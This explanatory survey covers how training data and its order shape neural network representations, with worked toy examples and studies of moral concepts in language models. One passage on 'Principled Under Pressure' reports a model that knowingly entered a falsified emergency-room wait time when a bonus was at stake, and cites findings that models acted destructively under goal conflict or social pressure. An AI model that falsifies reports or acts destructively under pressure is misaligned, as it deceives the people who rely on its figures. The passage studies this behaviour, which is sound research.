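# How training data and its order shape what neural networks represent, including moral concepts

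## What is a representation, and how does training produce one?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers using examples. As the numbers change, patterns of activity inside the network come to stand for properties of its input, such as fur in a photograph, the language of a sentence or the cruelty of an act in a story. Researchers call these patterns representations. Stecher's *From birth to loss of representations in artificial neural networks* lists four factors that shape them, namely the network's architecture, training objective, learning rule and data.

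The influence of training data raises two questions. The first is how the choice, variety and order of examples affect the representations that form. The second is whether this kind of learning is a good model of how people acquire moral concepts, as some philosophers have proposed since the 1990s. Even a full answer to the first could leave the second open, because a network and a child might arrive at similar categories in quite different ways.

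### How examples change a network

The basic part of a network is the unit, or neuron. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a function that acts as a threshold. The output is the unit's activation. Units sit in layers, and the activations of one layer are the input of the next. A loss function measures how far the network's prediction lies from the right answer. Gradient descent, as Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, set it out, then shifts every weight a little in whichever direction lowers the loss:

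new weight = old weight − ε × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

The learning rate, ε, sets the size of the step. The gradient is the list of all the slopes, one per weight.

An invented network with a single unit illustrates the arithmetic. The unit receives two inputs describing a short story. The first is 1 if somebody takes an object and 0 if not, and the second is 1 if the owner gave permission and 0 if not. The unit is trained to predict whether an apology follows (1 for yes, 0 for no). The weight on taking starts at 0.5 and the weight on permission at 0.25. The unit has no bias, and it outputs zero when its weighted sum is negative. The learning rate is 0.25 and the loss is the squared error.

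The first story is a theft, with taking and an apology but no permission. The output is 0.5 and the right answer is 1, so the loss is 0.25. The slope for the taking weight is −2 × (1 − 0.5) × 1 = −1, so that weight rises to 0.75. Because the story has no permission in it, the slope for the permission weight is −2 × (1 − 0.5) × 0 = 0, and that weight stays at 0.25. The next story is a loan, with taking and permission but no apology. The output is 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, but the right answer is 0, so both weights drop by 0.5, to 0.25 and −0.25. If thefts and loans keep alternating, the weights approach 1 and −1. The unit is then active for taking without permission and inactive otherwise, without anyone having written a rule about theft.

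The training data in the same toy example can vary in content, variety and order. Content is what the examples contain and in what proportions (the proportions are the data composition). If the stories came from a society in which borrowers apologise too, the weights on taking and permission would settle at 1 and 0, and the unit would respond to any taking, with or without permission. Variety is how widely the examples differ. If the stories were all thefts, the weight on permission would stay at 0.25, and the unit would eventually predict an apology more strongly for a loan (1.25) than for a theft (1). Order is the sequence in which the examples appear. Training on one theft and then one loan leaves the weights at 0.25 and −0.25, while training on the same loan first leaves them at 0.5625 and −0.125. In a network this small, that difference fades as the stories repeat. Content and variety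 also overlap, because dropping a kind of example changes both, so an experiment on one has to hold the other fixed.

Stein and Raidl collect real cases from image classifiers. Changing which labels go with which images alters how fast training settles and how well the network handles new images. In a 2009 experiment by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, a network learned to sort rectangles, ellipses and triangles. Its accuracy on new shapes depended on whether training began with regular shapes, such as squares and circles, and on when it moved on to harder ones. A deliberate order of this kind is called a curriculum. The effects of changing training data can be very hard to foresee. Koh and Liang found in 2017 that altering a single training image, too slightly for the eye to notice, could flip a classifier's answers on 16 of 30 test images.

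### Activations as points, properties as directions

A layer of two units produces two activations for each input, which we can plot as a point on a plane. For example, we can add a second unit to the story network and assume that training produced larger weights, to make the arithmetic easier. Unit 1 adds 3 for taking and subtracts 3 for permission, while unit 2 adds 4 for each. If we ignore thresholds, a theft is at (3, 4), a story with permission but no taking is at (−3, 4), and a loan, which has both, is at (0, 8). The plane of all possible points is the layer's activation space.

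Neither unit registers taking by itself. Unit 1 is at zero for a loan even though something changed hands, and unit 2 has the same value for taking as for permission. But taking always moves the point by (3, 4), whatever else the story contains. This shift is a feature direction, and permission has its own, (−3, 4). The loan's position is the sum of the two. The claim that large networks work this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises it by writing a layer's list of activations as the sum of the lists for all the concepts the layer encodes.

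To compare two directions, researchers use cosine similarity. Multiply the matching coordinates, add the products, and divide by the lengths of the two arrows. For taking and permission, both of length 5, this gives

[(3 × −3) + (4 × 4)] / (5 × 5) = 7/25 = 0.28

A cosine of 1 means that the directions are the same, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they are opposite. At 0.28 they are about 74 degrees apart, and this overlap distorts the measurement of a property. To read a property off a point, we project the point onto the property's direction, which means measuring how far along that direction it lies. A theft lies 5 along the direction for taking. The story with permission and no taking should lie at 0, but it lies at 0.28 × 5 = 1.4. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe this spill-over as interference. A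 feature direction's entanglement is the degree to which it overlaps with others.

In real models, the lists of activations are longer. OLMo-2 1B, a small open language model from the research institute Ai2, has 16 layers with 2,048 activations each, so each layer represents a text as a point in a 2,048-dimensional space. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) estimated six directions in such spaces, one for each of the moral foundations, the categories of moral concern (care, fairness, loyalty and so on) proposed by Moral Foundations Theory. The average cosine between them was about 0.22 to 0.27 across layers. It would be near 1 if the model had only a general detector for moral subject matter, because the six directions would be nearly the same, and near 0 if the foundations had nothing in common inside the model. The measured values suggest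 that the directions are mostly separate but have a shared part. Some sharing is unsurprising because each direction came from contrasting moral sentences with neutral ones, and Reblitz-Richardson has not ruled out that the shared part reflects the emotional charge of moral language in general.

Researchers can only partly explain why training would produce directions. Beckmann and Queloz point out that a straight line is the simplest way to tell inputs apart. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports theoretical work that derives directions from the prediction task combined with built-in tendencies of gradient descent. Directions would also let a layer hold more features than it has units, which is called superposition, though the features would then interfere with each other. Researchers disagree about how far real networks do this. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*,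 argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and that most single neurons are understandable. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. If superposition is rarer than believed, features can still be described as directions, because a single unit is itself a direction along its own axis, but we should expect those directions to be less tangled.

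For Beckmann and Queloz, a direction that correlates with a property represents it only if the network also uses the direction to produce its output. They add this requirement because any system that predicts text well will contain quantities that correlate with whatever the text is about. Their main example is a feature in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that became active for the Golden Gate Bridge across several languages and in pictures. When researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge when asked about its physical form. Much of the evidence on moral directions is weaker because it comes from linear probes, simple classifiers that test whether a property can be read off a network's activations. A probe can read a property from the activations even if the network doesn't use it.

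### How language models are built up in stages

A language model trains by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. On Beckmann and Queloz's account, features arise because they lower the loss, even though the task doesn't specify them. A model will learn to distinguish the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge if doing so improves its predictions of what follows, and it will never learn a distinction that doesn't improve them. Which moral concepts it learns therefore depends heavily on the training text. Betrayals and greetings lead to different sentences in almost anything people write, so a model should learn to separate them. But it will learn to distinguish a broken promise from a promise that circumstances have cancelled only if the text that follows them differs often enough.

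Training usually runs in stages. Pretraining, the long first stage, uses a huge and varied body of text. Post-training comes last and turns the text predictor into an assistant with intended behaviour, often using a dataset orders of magnitude smaller. Many developers now add midtraining between the two. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the term for any intermediate phase, but notes that it has no standard definition. Midtraining data are typically more specialised (code, mathematics, examples of instructions) and mixed with general text. *ReMiT* (2026) adds that developers lower the learning rate almost to zero during this phase, so ε in the formula above shrinks just as the better data arrive. The stages therefore put the data in an order, and the same document can have a different effect depending on where in that order it appears.

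Some evidence suggests that pretraining supplies the moral directions. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports directions for all five foundations it tested in each of seven models that had only been pretrained, and reports that post-training then changed them selectively. But the criteria were lenient. One required a randomly chosen text on the right side of the distinction to outscore one on the wrong side more than 55% of the time, where chance is 50%.

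### Three senses of moral content

Saying that a language model has moral concepts can mean that it detects when a text is about morality, that it distinguishes right from wrong (or one moral concern from another), or that its own behaviour follows such distinctions. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the next.

Detection is the easiest to show. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used pairs of sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Probes on OLMo-2 1B distinguished the moral sentence from the neutral one with close to 95% accuracy after only 4,000 training steps. But a classifier that just counts words gets about 86% on the same material, so the probes may be detecting little more than loaded words.

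A test of distinction needs pairs that can't be told apart by vocabulary alone. In another set of pairs from the same study, a girl lies to her parents either to protect her younger brother or to humiliate him. The verb is the same, and the words that differ are fairly mild on their own, so it is the combination of words that separates the two acts. Average probe accuracy on such pairs levelled off near 77%, compared with 96% for the single-word pairs. Telling one moral concern from another is a different ability. A model might sort stories about fairness from stories about loyalty and still have no direction that separates fair acts from unfair ones.

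Behaviour has to be tested separately. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gave models the same situations twice, once as an outside judge and once as the person who has to act. In one situation, a hospital administrator named Dana must report the average emergency-room wait, which is 38 minutes, but a bonus that covers three jobs, including Dana's, depends on a figure below 30. Ai2's OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently favoured the honest figure as judge, but in Dana's place it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs. In about one in five of the scenarios that passed screening, the model took the action it had judged wrong. It did so less often in matched versions without the pressure.

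Part of this gap probably arises because the models had less time to reason before acting. They gave their judgments after written reasoning but chose actions by immediately answering with a single letter, and letting the model reason about the stakes first narrowed the gap. The menus were also fixed and the models small. Still, the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same split in freer settings, where models that scored well on tests of moral judgment acted destructively when goals conflicted or they came under social pressure. The most telling comparison in Reblitz-Richardson's study is between two models that Meta and Ai2 post-trained separately from the same pretrained Llama-3.1 weights. Only Meta's model showed the gap, so the comparison does not depend on the gap's size. Because the two models shared the same pretraining, any moral distinctions it produced could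 not by themselves have determined how the finished models would act.

The inference from behavior to representation fails too. In the models that Reblitz-Richardson studied earlier, refusals drew on a narrow part of the moral representation, the part concerned with harm. So even if a model reliably refuses harmful requests, we can learn almost nothing from its refusals about how it represents loyalty or fairness.

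## How can researchers see what a network has learned, and when?

Researchers can learn little from a finished language model about when its representations formed, so a few developers also publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The two families of open models used most often in this research are OLMo, from Ai2, and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. Reblitz-Richardson used 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, one every 1,000 training steps from step 0 to step 36,000, when the model had been trained on about 76 billion tokens. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) used six Pythia models of different sizes, with eight checkpoints of each between steps 1,000 and 143,000.

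Published checkpoints can be faulty. Before running any experiments, Xun compared the weight files and found that a widely copied release of Pythia-2.8B had identical weights under different step labels. A curve drawn from those files would have made it look as if the model had stopped learning.

### Probes and their controls

A linear probe, like a single unit, computes a weighted sum of a layer's activations plus a constant. It assigns the input to one class if the total is above zero and to the other if not. Researchers freeze the network, train the probe on labelled examples, and test it on examples it has not seen. Reblitz-Richardson trained one probe for every layer of every checkpoint, using activations averaged over the whole sentence. Plotting probe accuracy against the network's training step shows when a distinction becomes readable.

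Because the probe itself learns, a high score may come from the probe and not from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, always the same one for that word, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. No grammatical property predicts such labels, so the probe has to memorise words. They called the gap between the two scores selectivity:

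selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and the random labels with 71.2%, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A more complex probe with a hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. Its high score on parts of speech is much weaker evidence of what ELMo represents, because it could learn almost any labels from the same activations. Layers can also rank differently on selectivity than on accuracy. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because individual words are easier to recognise in the first. Two checkpoints could switch rank in the same way.

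Control tasks have their own weakness. They attach random labels to words, and the network's activations contain information about which word it is reading, so a high control score may not be due to the probe alone. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new type of probe scored 74% on random labels, which made it look unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

A control has to match the shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies activations from successive points in a model's reasoning. The shortcut there is position, so the control gives each position one random label. For moral sentences the shortcut is loaded vocabulary, so a word-counting classifier is an important baseline. Reblitz-Richardson compared four sets of sentence pairs and found that probes succeeded earlier in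 training on the sets that word counts could separate better. The order in which distinctions become readable may therefore partly reflect how well word counts alone can separate them.

A stricter test is whether probes still work on new words. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on three kinds of pair, such as those in which only the motive differs, and tested them on a fourth kind with almost entirely different contrasting words. On the final OLMo-2 1B model, the probes scored 84.8% and the word counter 59.8%. This is good evidence that the probes had not just learned a list of words, but the comparison is a little unfair because a word counter has no information about words it wasn't trained on. The probes might still be responding to how pleasant the new words are ("safe" against "hurt"), which could be tested with a baseline that uses the general meaning of single words.

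Even a well-controlled probe can give a meaningless curve if the test items change between checkpoints. Lam-Muir (2026), in *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, trained a small model to follow chains of relations to one of 40 possible answers, and probed it for correct answers that it did not yet give. The probe's accuracy was 5.6%, compared with 2.5% for both guessing and a probe on an untrained copy of the network. However, a baseline that used only how common each answer was reached 4.8%, which accounts for most of the apparent gain. Lam-Muir planned to track the probe's accuracy over training, but a question qualified only while the model was getting it wrong. Questions therefore dropped out as the model improved, and none qualified throughout the stage. Any trend would have mixed changes in the network with changes in the questions, so Lam-Muir decided not to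 report one.

### When accuracy stops changing

Reblitz-Richardson avoided that problem by using the same sentences at every checkpoint, but average accuracy on the moral and neutral pairs was already 0.942 at step 4,000 and only 0.953 at step 36,000. Accuracy therefore shows almost nothing about what changed during the last eight ninths of the period. A sentence counts as correct whether it lies just inside the right side of the boundary or far beyond it, so the score would stay the same if the two groups of sentences moved further apart.

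To see past this ceiling, Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations and measured how much it took to break the probe. For layer ℓ, with activations h and a trained probe f, the critical noise is

σ*(ℓ) = min { σ ∈ S : A(f, h + ε) < τ }, where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

A is the probe's accuracy on the test sentences. The noise ε is one random number per activation, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. S is the set of noise levels tried (0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100). The threshold τ is an accuracy of 0.6, while guessing would give 0.5. Critical noise is the lowest of these levels at which accuracy drops below 60%, and a layer whose accuracy stays at or above 60% at every level is assigned 100. A low value means the representation is fragile.

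Critical noise can differ even when accuracy without noise is the same. Suppose, as an invented example, that every moral sentence lies 1 unit to one side of the probe's boundary and every neutral sentence 1 unit to the other. The probe is perfect without noise, and if we could try every noise level, its accuracy would drop below 60% at about σ = 3.95. If the sentences lay 4 units from the boundary, the probe would still be perfect without noise, but its accuracy would drop below 60% only at about σ = 15.8.

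Critical noise is a flawed measure of robustness because it depends on the scale of the activations. If we multiply every activation in the first case by 8, the sentences lie 8 units from the boundary and the critical noise rises to about 31.6. The representation seems eight times as robust, although we have only changed the units.

Reblitz-Richardson found that OLMo-2 1B does something similar. The typical size of an activation (its root mean square) grows about eightfold from the early layers to the late ones, so the same noise is a much bigger disturbance early on. At step 36,000 the late layers appeared to be seven times as robust as the early ones. Reblitz-Richardson then rescaled the activations of each layer at each checkpoint to the same typical size, retrained the probes and repeated the test. The late layers' advantage shrank to about two to one, and the change over time almost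 disappeared:

| Average over all layers | Step 4,000 | Step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 0.942 | 0.953 |
| Critical noise, raw | 18.3 | 4.7 |
| Critical noise, rescaled | 13.8 | 15.0 |

The apparent steep loss of robustness was mostly a change in the size of the activations. Reblitz-Richardson still recommends the raw measure for comparisons within one layer, arguing that the scale is then fixed. But the flat line suggests that the scale also changes between checkpoints, so comparisons of the same layer over time need rescaling too. After rescaling, critical noise provides little more information than accuracy about the later part of training. Either the moral representation settled by step 4,000 or it changed in ways that neither measure can detect.

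### Following the whole space and its single features

Probes can only find distinctions that somebody has thought to label. Another method needs no labels and instead measures how similar a network's responses to different inputs are. In the two-unit story network described earlier, a theft was at (3, 4), a story with permission but no taking at (−3, 4), and a loan at (0, 8). The cosine is 0.28 between the theft and the permission story, and 0.8 between the loan and either of them. These numbers form the network's similarity matrix. Suppose a second network is identical except that its two units have swapped places. Its permission story is at (4, −3), which has a cosine of −0.96 with the original position, so a unit-by-unit comparison makes the networks' representations of that story look nearly opposite. The two similarity matrices are the same, which correctly reflects that the networks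 differ only in the order of their units.

Researchers can also see what a network has learned by measuring distances between inputs inside it. In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, Doimo (2025) examined which images are each other's nearest neighbours inside a classifier and where images crowd together, and how both change across layers and during training. Doimo used labels only afterwards, to interpret the clusters.

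Researchers can also directly compare activations from different checkpoints of one training run. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) computed the cosine similarity between activations for every pair of checkpoints, using the middle layers of three open models. In OLMo-1B, accuracy on English subject–verb agreement mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but the activations kept changing up to 3 trillion. Cosine similarity ignores overall size, so growing or shrinking activations can't explain this change. A flat accuracy curve is therefore poor evidence that learning has stopped.

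However, similarity scores don't show what changed, and large features can hide changes in small ones. If a text's language moves a point by 10 units and the wrongness of an act moves it by 1, the network could completely reorganise how it represents wrongness and the matrix would barely change.

To identify the features involved, Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders. A crosscoder is a small additional network that rewrites the activations of several checkpoints as combinations of features from one shared list:

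f = ReLU( Σ W_enc(c) · x(c) + b_enc )

x̂(c) = W_dec(c) · f + b_dec(c)

Here x(c) stands for the activations of checkpoint c on a text. The first line adds up contributions from all the checkpoints to get f, the strength of each feature, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The second line uses those strengths to reconstruct each checkpoint's activations as x̂(c). A feature has a single strength for a given text but a separate direction in each checkpoint. If its direction has almost no length at an early checkpoint and a substantial length at a later one, the feature apparently emerged between them.

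Bayazit and colleagues also estimated how much each feature helped the model choose the right verb form, based on how the odds of the right answer would change if the feature were set to zero. In Pythia-1B, the features that mattered after 1 billion tokens included a detector for the fragment "-ans", as in "vans". By 286 billion tokens, they included one for nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions". People named the features after reading the texts that activated each one most, so the names are partly a matter of judgment. Features from very early checkpoints were often hard to interpret.

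Crosscoders can also make a feature seem to appear later in training than it did. To keep most features inactive, crosscoder training usually adds a penalty equal to each feature's strength times the length of its directions. Suppose a feature with strength 1 contributes 0.1 to the activations at an early checkpoint and 2 at a later one. Leaving it out of the early checkpoint adds 0.01 to the squared error, while including it in full adds 0.1 to the penalty. The crosscoder therefore shrinks the early direction to zero, and the feature seems absent from that checkpoint.

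In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call this complete shrinkage. They also describe latent decoupling, in which a crosscoder represents the same concept with one feature in one model and a combination of other features in the other. When they compared the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B, one or both problems affected most of the 3,176 features that a standard crosscoder had marked as unique to the chat model. A crosscoder that keeps only the strongest features and drops the length penalty largely avoided both problems. The loss function Bayazit and colleagues report includes the length penalty, so some of their emerging features may have been weakly present before.

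### From behaviour back to the data

Probes, similarity matrices and crosscoders show what training has produced, but they leave open which examples were responsible. Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if one training example had been missing:

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The training example is z and the output to be explained is z′. ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and H, the Hessian, describes how the loss curves as the weights change. The simplest version omits H and takes the dot product of the two gradients. In the one-unit story network, at its starting weights of 0.5 and 0.25, a theft has the gradient (−1, 0) and a loan has (1.5, 1.5). Two thefts give (−1 × −1) + (0 × 0) = 1, while a theft and a loan give (−1 × 1.5) + (0 × 1.5) = −1.5. So training on a theft improves predictions for other thefts and worsens predictions for loans.

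The full formula assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss rises in every direction. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains that neural networks usually violate this assumption. Even an exact calculation could mislead, because the effect of removing one example varies a lot with chance differences between training runs, and a group of examples can matter even when none of them matters alone.

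Sindlinger and colleagues tested how well the scores work. They removed the sentences relevant to a grammatical construction or a fact from a corpus, then trained small GPT-2-type models with and without them. For test items that only the model trained on the full corpus got right, they checked how many of the ten most influential sentences came from the removed set. The best method reached 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself" and at most 35% for facts. A standard word-matching formula from search engines scored 100% on the reflexives without access to the model. For facts learned from Wikipedia, two thirds of the top ten sentences mentioned only half of the fact, for example Paris without France.

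A model may learn a grammatical construction partly from sentences that don't contain it. "The boy hurt his knee" could plausibly teach something about "The boy hurt himself". To test this, researchers have to remove such sentences and train again. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, did so for 15 grammatical phenomena. They ranked the sentences of a Wikipedia corpus by influence, set aside those that matched their filters for the phenomenon, and deleted the top 60,000 of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. Then they trained a model from scratch with the same initial weights, data order and settings. For comparison, they trained another model without 60,000 random sentences of matching length and similar word frequency.

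Deleting the influential sentences lowered accuracy more for all 15 phenomena and all five sets of initial weights, with a median extra loss of about 12 percentage points. Deleting the sentences that mattered for some other phenomenon lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.3 points, so the influential sentences were not just generally useful. The scores had identified sentences that contributed to learning the phenomenon, including many that a search for the construction would have missed.

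Retraining is the only one of these methods that directly tests the data's causal role. If two runs start from the same weights and differ only in their data, any systematic difference between the finished models comes from the data. In practice it is hard to change only one thing. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences about a fact, the model sometimes got better at other facts. For example, without Warsaw as a competing answer, it could correctly name Prague as the Czech capital. Their paired models also read their data in independently shuffled orders, with one random start per corpus size, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences. The matched deletions and repeated starts that Dai and colleagues used protect better against these problems, but they multiply the computation required. Their models had only about 67 million parameters, so the results may not hold for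 large models. Studying representations also requires combining retraining with another method, since two models can give the same answers in different ways.

### Does the network use what a probe can read?

A probe can detect a property that the network doesn't use, so researchers also change the activations and observe the output. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a test in which Elazar and colleagues used a probe to find a property's direction, removed that direction from the activations and measured how the model's performance changed. Other researchers push the activations along the direction. Almost any large enough change will disturb a network, so these experiments need a comparison with random directions.

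Xun ran such a comparison across the Pythia models. From step 1,000 onward, probes could read the target variable almost perfectly in every model. The models' own answers took much longer to reflect it, and in the largest model they separated right from wrong reliably only at the last checkpoint. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, it moved the answers the wrong way. Chance alone would produce about two clear effects among the 48 combinations.

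The networks may still have used the variable. Xun pushed at only one place in each network, and a network could use the same information along a different direction or at another layer. The tasks were also narrow, and a variable that is almost perfectly readable after 1,000 steps may reflect little more than the prompt's wording. A smaller test on two OLMo-2 models gave weaker evidence of the same pattern. Still, researchers could not have predicted from the probe's accuracy that pushing along its direction would do so little.

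Probe accuracy fails to predict the outcome of interventions in other models too. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models that handle both images and text, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. Probes were at or near 100% accuracy in both. Changing the activations along a single direction had the intended selective effect in Chameleon-7B, but in BAGEL neither one direction nor several together did. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranks individual features by their weight in a probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's output is to them. Interventions suggested that many of the probe's top-ranked features did little to drive behaviour.

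The only result so far for moral content is exploratory. Reblitz-Richardson changed the activations of OLMo-3 7B one layer at a time and measured the effect on its output for the moral sentence pairs. At the last checkpoint, changes to the first layer had the largest effect, although probes detected the moral distinction best in the middle of the network. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the network may store moral information in one place and use it in another. But the experiment had no control to show that the effect was specific to morality, and changes to the first layer should have large effects on any sentences because every later layer depends on it.

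## Why do networks learn broad distinctions before fine ones?

A network's representations tend to separate broad categories, such as animals and plants, before finer ones, such as birds and fish, even though developers usually shuffle the training data. Researchers call this progressive differentiation. The sequence comes from the statistics of the data and the way gradient descent changes weights, not from a curriculum chosen by a trainer.

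The standard example is a small dataset that Rumelhart and Todd published in 1993. It covers eight living things (two trees, two flowers, two birds and two fish) and four relations, including "can" and "has". For the input "robin can", the network should output "grow", "move" and "fly". Each living thing has its own input unit, so at the start a robin is no more similar to a canary than to an oak. The network has to learn any similarity between them from the properties they share. When Rogers and McClelland trained a network on data of this kind, it first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual species.

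### Why strong patterns grow first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, explained why networks learn broad distinctions before fine ones by simplifying the network until they could solve its equations. Their deep linear network has two layers of weights and no threshold functions. It can compute only what a single layer could, but it learns very differently.

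In an invented example, a network receives the name of one of four acts and has to predict five properties, each with two opposite poles. A 0 means that the property doesn't apply.

| Property | Lie | Steal | Comfort | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger (+1) or gratitude (−1) | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Secrecy (+1) or openness (−1) | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Punishment (+1) or praise (−1) | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
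| False statement (+1) or missing object (−1) | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Kind words (+1) or gift (−1) | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 |

A standard technique, singular value decomposition, rewrites such a table M as a sum of separate patterns:

M = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + s₃u₃v₃ᵀ

Each v places the four acts on one side or the other of a distinction, and each u lists the properties that go with it. The singular value, s, measures how much of the table the pattern accounts for. In this table every filled cell belongs to only one pattern, so a pattern's s is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The broad pattern, which separates lying and stealing from comforting and sharing, covers twelve entries of +1 or −1, so its singular value is √12 ≈ 3.46. The pattern that separates lying from stealing and the one that separates comforting from sharing cover two entries each, so each has a singular value of √2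 ≈ 1.41.

If the weights start small and the learning rate is low, the network learns each pattern almost independently of the others. Let c be the strength of a pattern in the first layer of weights and d its strength in the second. Its strength in the whole network is a = c × d, and the error disappears when a equals s. Gradient descent then gives

τ dc/dt = d(s − cd)

τ dd/dt = c(s − cd)

Time, t, is the number of passes through the data, and τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. (Saxe and colleagues average over the examples, while this example adds them up, so their τ is also divided by the number of examples.) Each layer's rate of change is multiplied by the strength of the other layer. When both are near zero, neither can change quickly, however large the error is. Small starting weights also keep c and d roughly equal, so the product rule gives

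τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

With a starting strength of a0, the solution is

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a0)

This is an S-shaped curve. At first a grows exponentially at the rate 2s/τ, so patterns with a large singular value pull ahead. Growth slows as a approaches s. Setting a to s/2 gives the time at which a pattern reaches half its final strength:

t = (τ/2s) × ln(s/a0 − 1)

If a0 is 0.01, the broad pattern reaches half its final strength at about 0.84τ, when the two fine patterns are at only 7% of theirs. The fine patterns reach half strength at about 1.75τ. For a while, the network represents lying and stealing as almost the same act, although it clearly separates both from comforting and sharing. The broad pattern also grows fairly suddenly, taking 0.63τ to go from 10% to 90% of its final strength. A smaller a0 delays this growth but doesn't change how long it takes.

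In a network with a single layer of weights, all three patterns reach half their final strength at the same time, about 0.69τ, because each follows τ db/dt = s − b, where b is the pattern's current strength and s is its final strength. The large gap between the times when broad and fine distinctions are learned therefore depends on having at least two layers, because a weak pattern has to grow in each layer before it has much effect on the output.

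### When fine distinctions come first

The order depends on the singular values, and a broad distinction doesn't always have the largest one. If the table had seven properties separating lying from stealing instead of one, the singular value for that distinction would be √14 ≈ 3.74, and the network would learn it before the broad one. Changing the data can therefore reverse the order even when the architecture and learning rule stay the same.

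Saxe and colleagues explain why networks usually learn broad distinctions first. They modelled data in which properties pass down a family tree and occasionally change along a branch, roughly as in evolution. Items on the same large branch share many properties, and the broader split always has the larger singular value. But the researchers also constructed cases in which neighbouring categories have opposite properties, which gives the finer split the larger value. Whether moral language resembles the first kind of data depends on how many consequences and reactions different kinds of wrongs share in the texts people write.

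A pattern can also be too weak for the network to learn at all. Saxe and colleagues analysed a category of K items that share L properties, hidden in a dataset of N items and F properties. A category member has each of those properties with probability p, and every other combination of item and property occurs with a lower probability q. They define the category's coherence as

C = (p − q)² / [q(1 − q)] × KL / √(NF)

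If a category's coherence, C, is 1 or less, the network doesn't learn it. Suppose there are 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, with p = 1 and q = 0.5, so that the first factor is 1. A category of 40 items that share 40 properties has a coherence of 1.26, so the network learns it. A category of 30 items that share 30 properties has a coherence of only 0.71, so the network can't distinguish it from noise. The formula covers only simple, non-overlapping categories, but it suggests that a network won't always learn a finer distinction by training longer on the same data.

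### Mistakes that the data never taught

Learning patterns one at a time also produces temporary errors. A smaller dataset from Saxe and colleagues contains a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, and only the canary can fly. The network predicts whether the salmon can fly by summing contributions from different patterns, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. After training, the pattern common to all four living things adds 1/4, the animal–plant pattern adds 1/4, and the bird–fish pattern subtracts 1/2. The total is 0, which is correct, but a network that has learned only the first two patterns predicts 1/2.

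During training, though, the two positive contributions grow before the negative one. If the network fully learned them before it began learning the bird–fish pattern, the prediction would be 1/2. But the learning curves overlap, so with a starting strength of 0.01 the prediction peaks at about 0.3 before falling back towards 0. The network has over-generalised from canaries to salmon, although no training example described a flying fish. Gradient descent follows the steepest decrease in total error, which can briefly make the prediction for one item worse while greatly improving most others.

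A false association in a checkpoint from halfway through training is not good evidence that the training text contained it. For example, a network that has learned to separate harmful acts from helpful ones, but not yet lying from stealing, might well predict that something will go missing after a lie.

### The same sequence in a small transformer

Modern language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier words when predicting the next one. In *Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge from the Experience*, Jones and McClelland (2025) tested whether the theory still describes a transformer. They turned the Rumelhart and Todd dataset into 92 short sentences, such as "robin can move", and trained a transformer with one layer and one attention mechanism to predict the last word.

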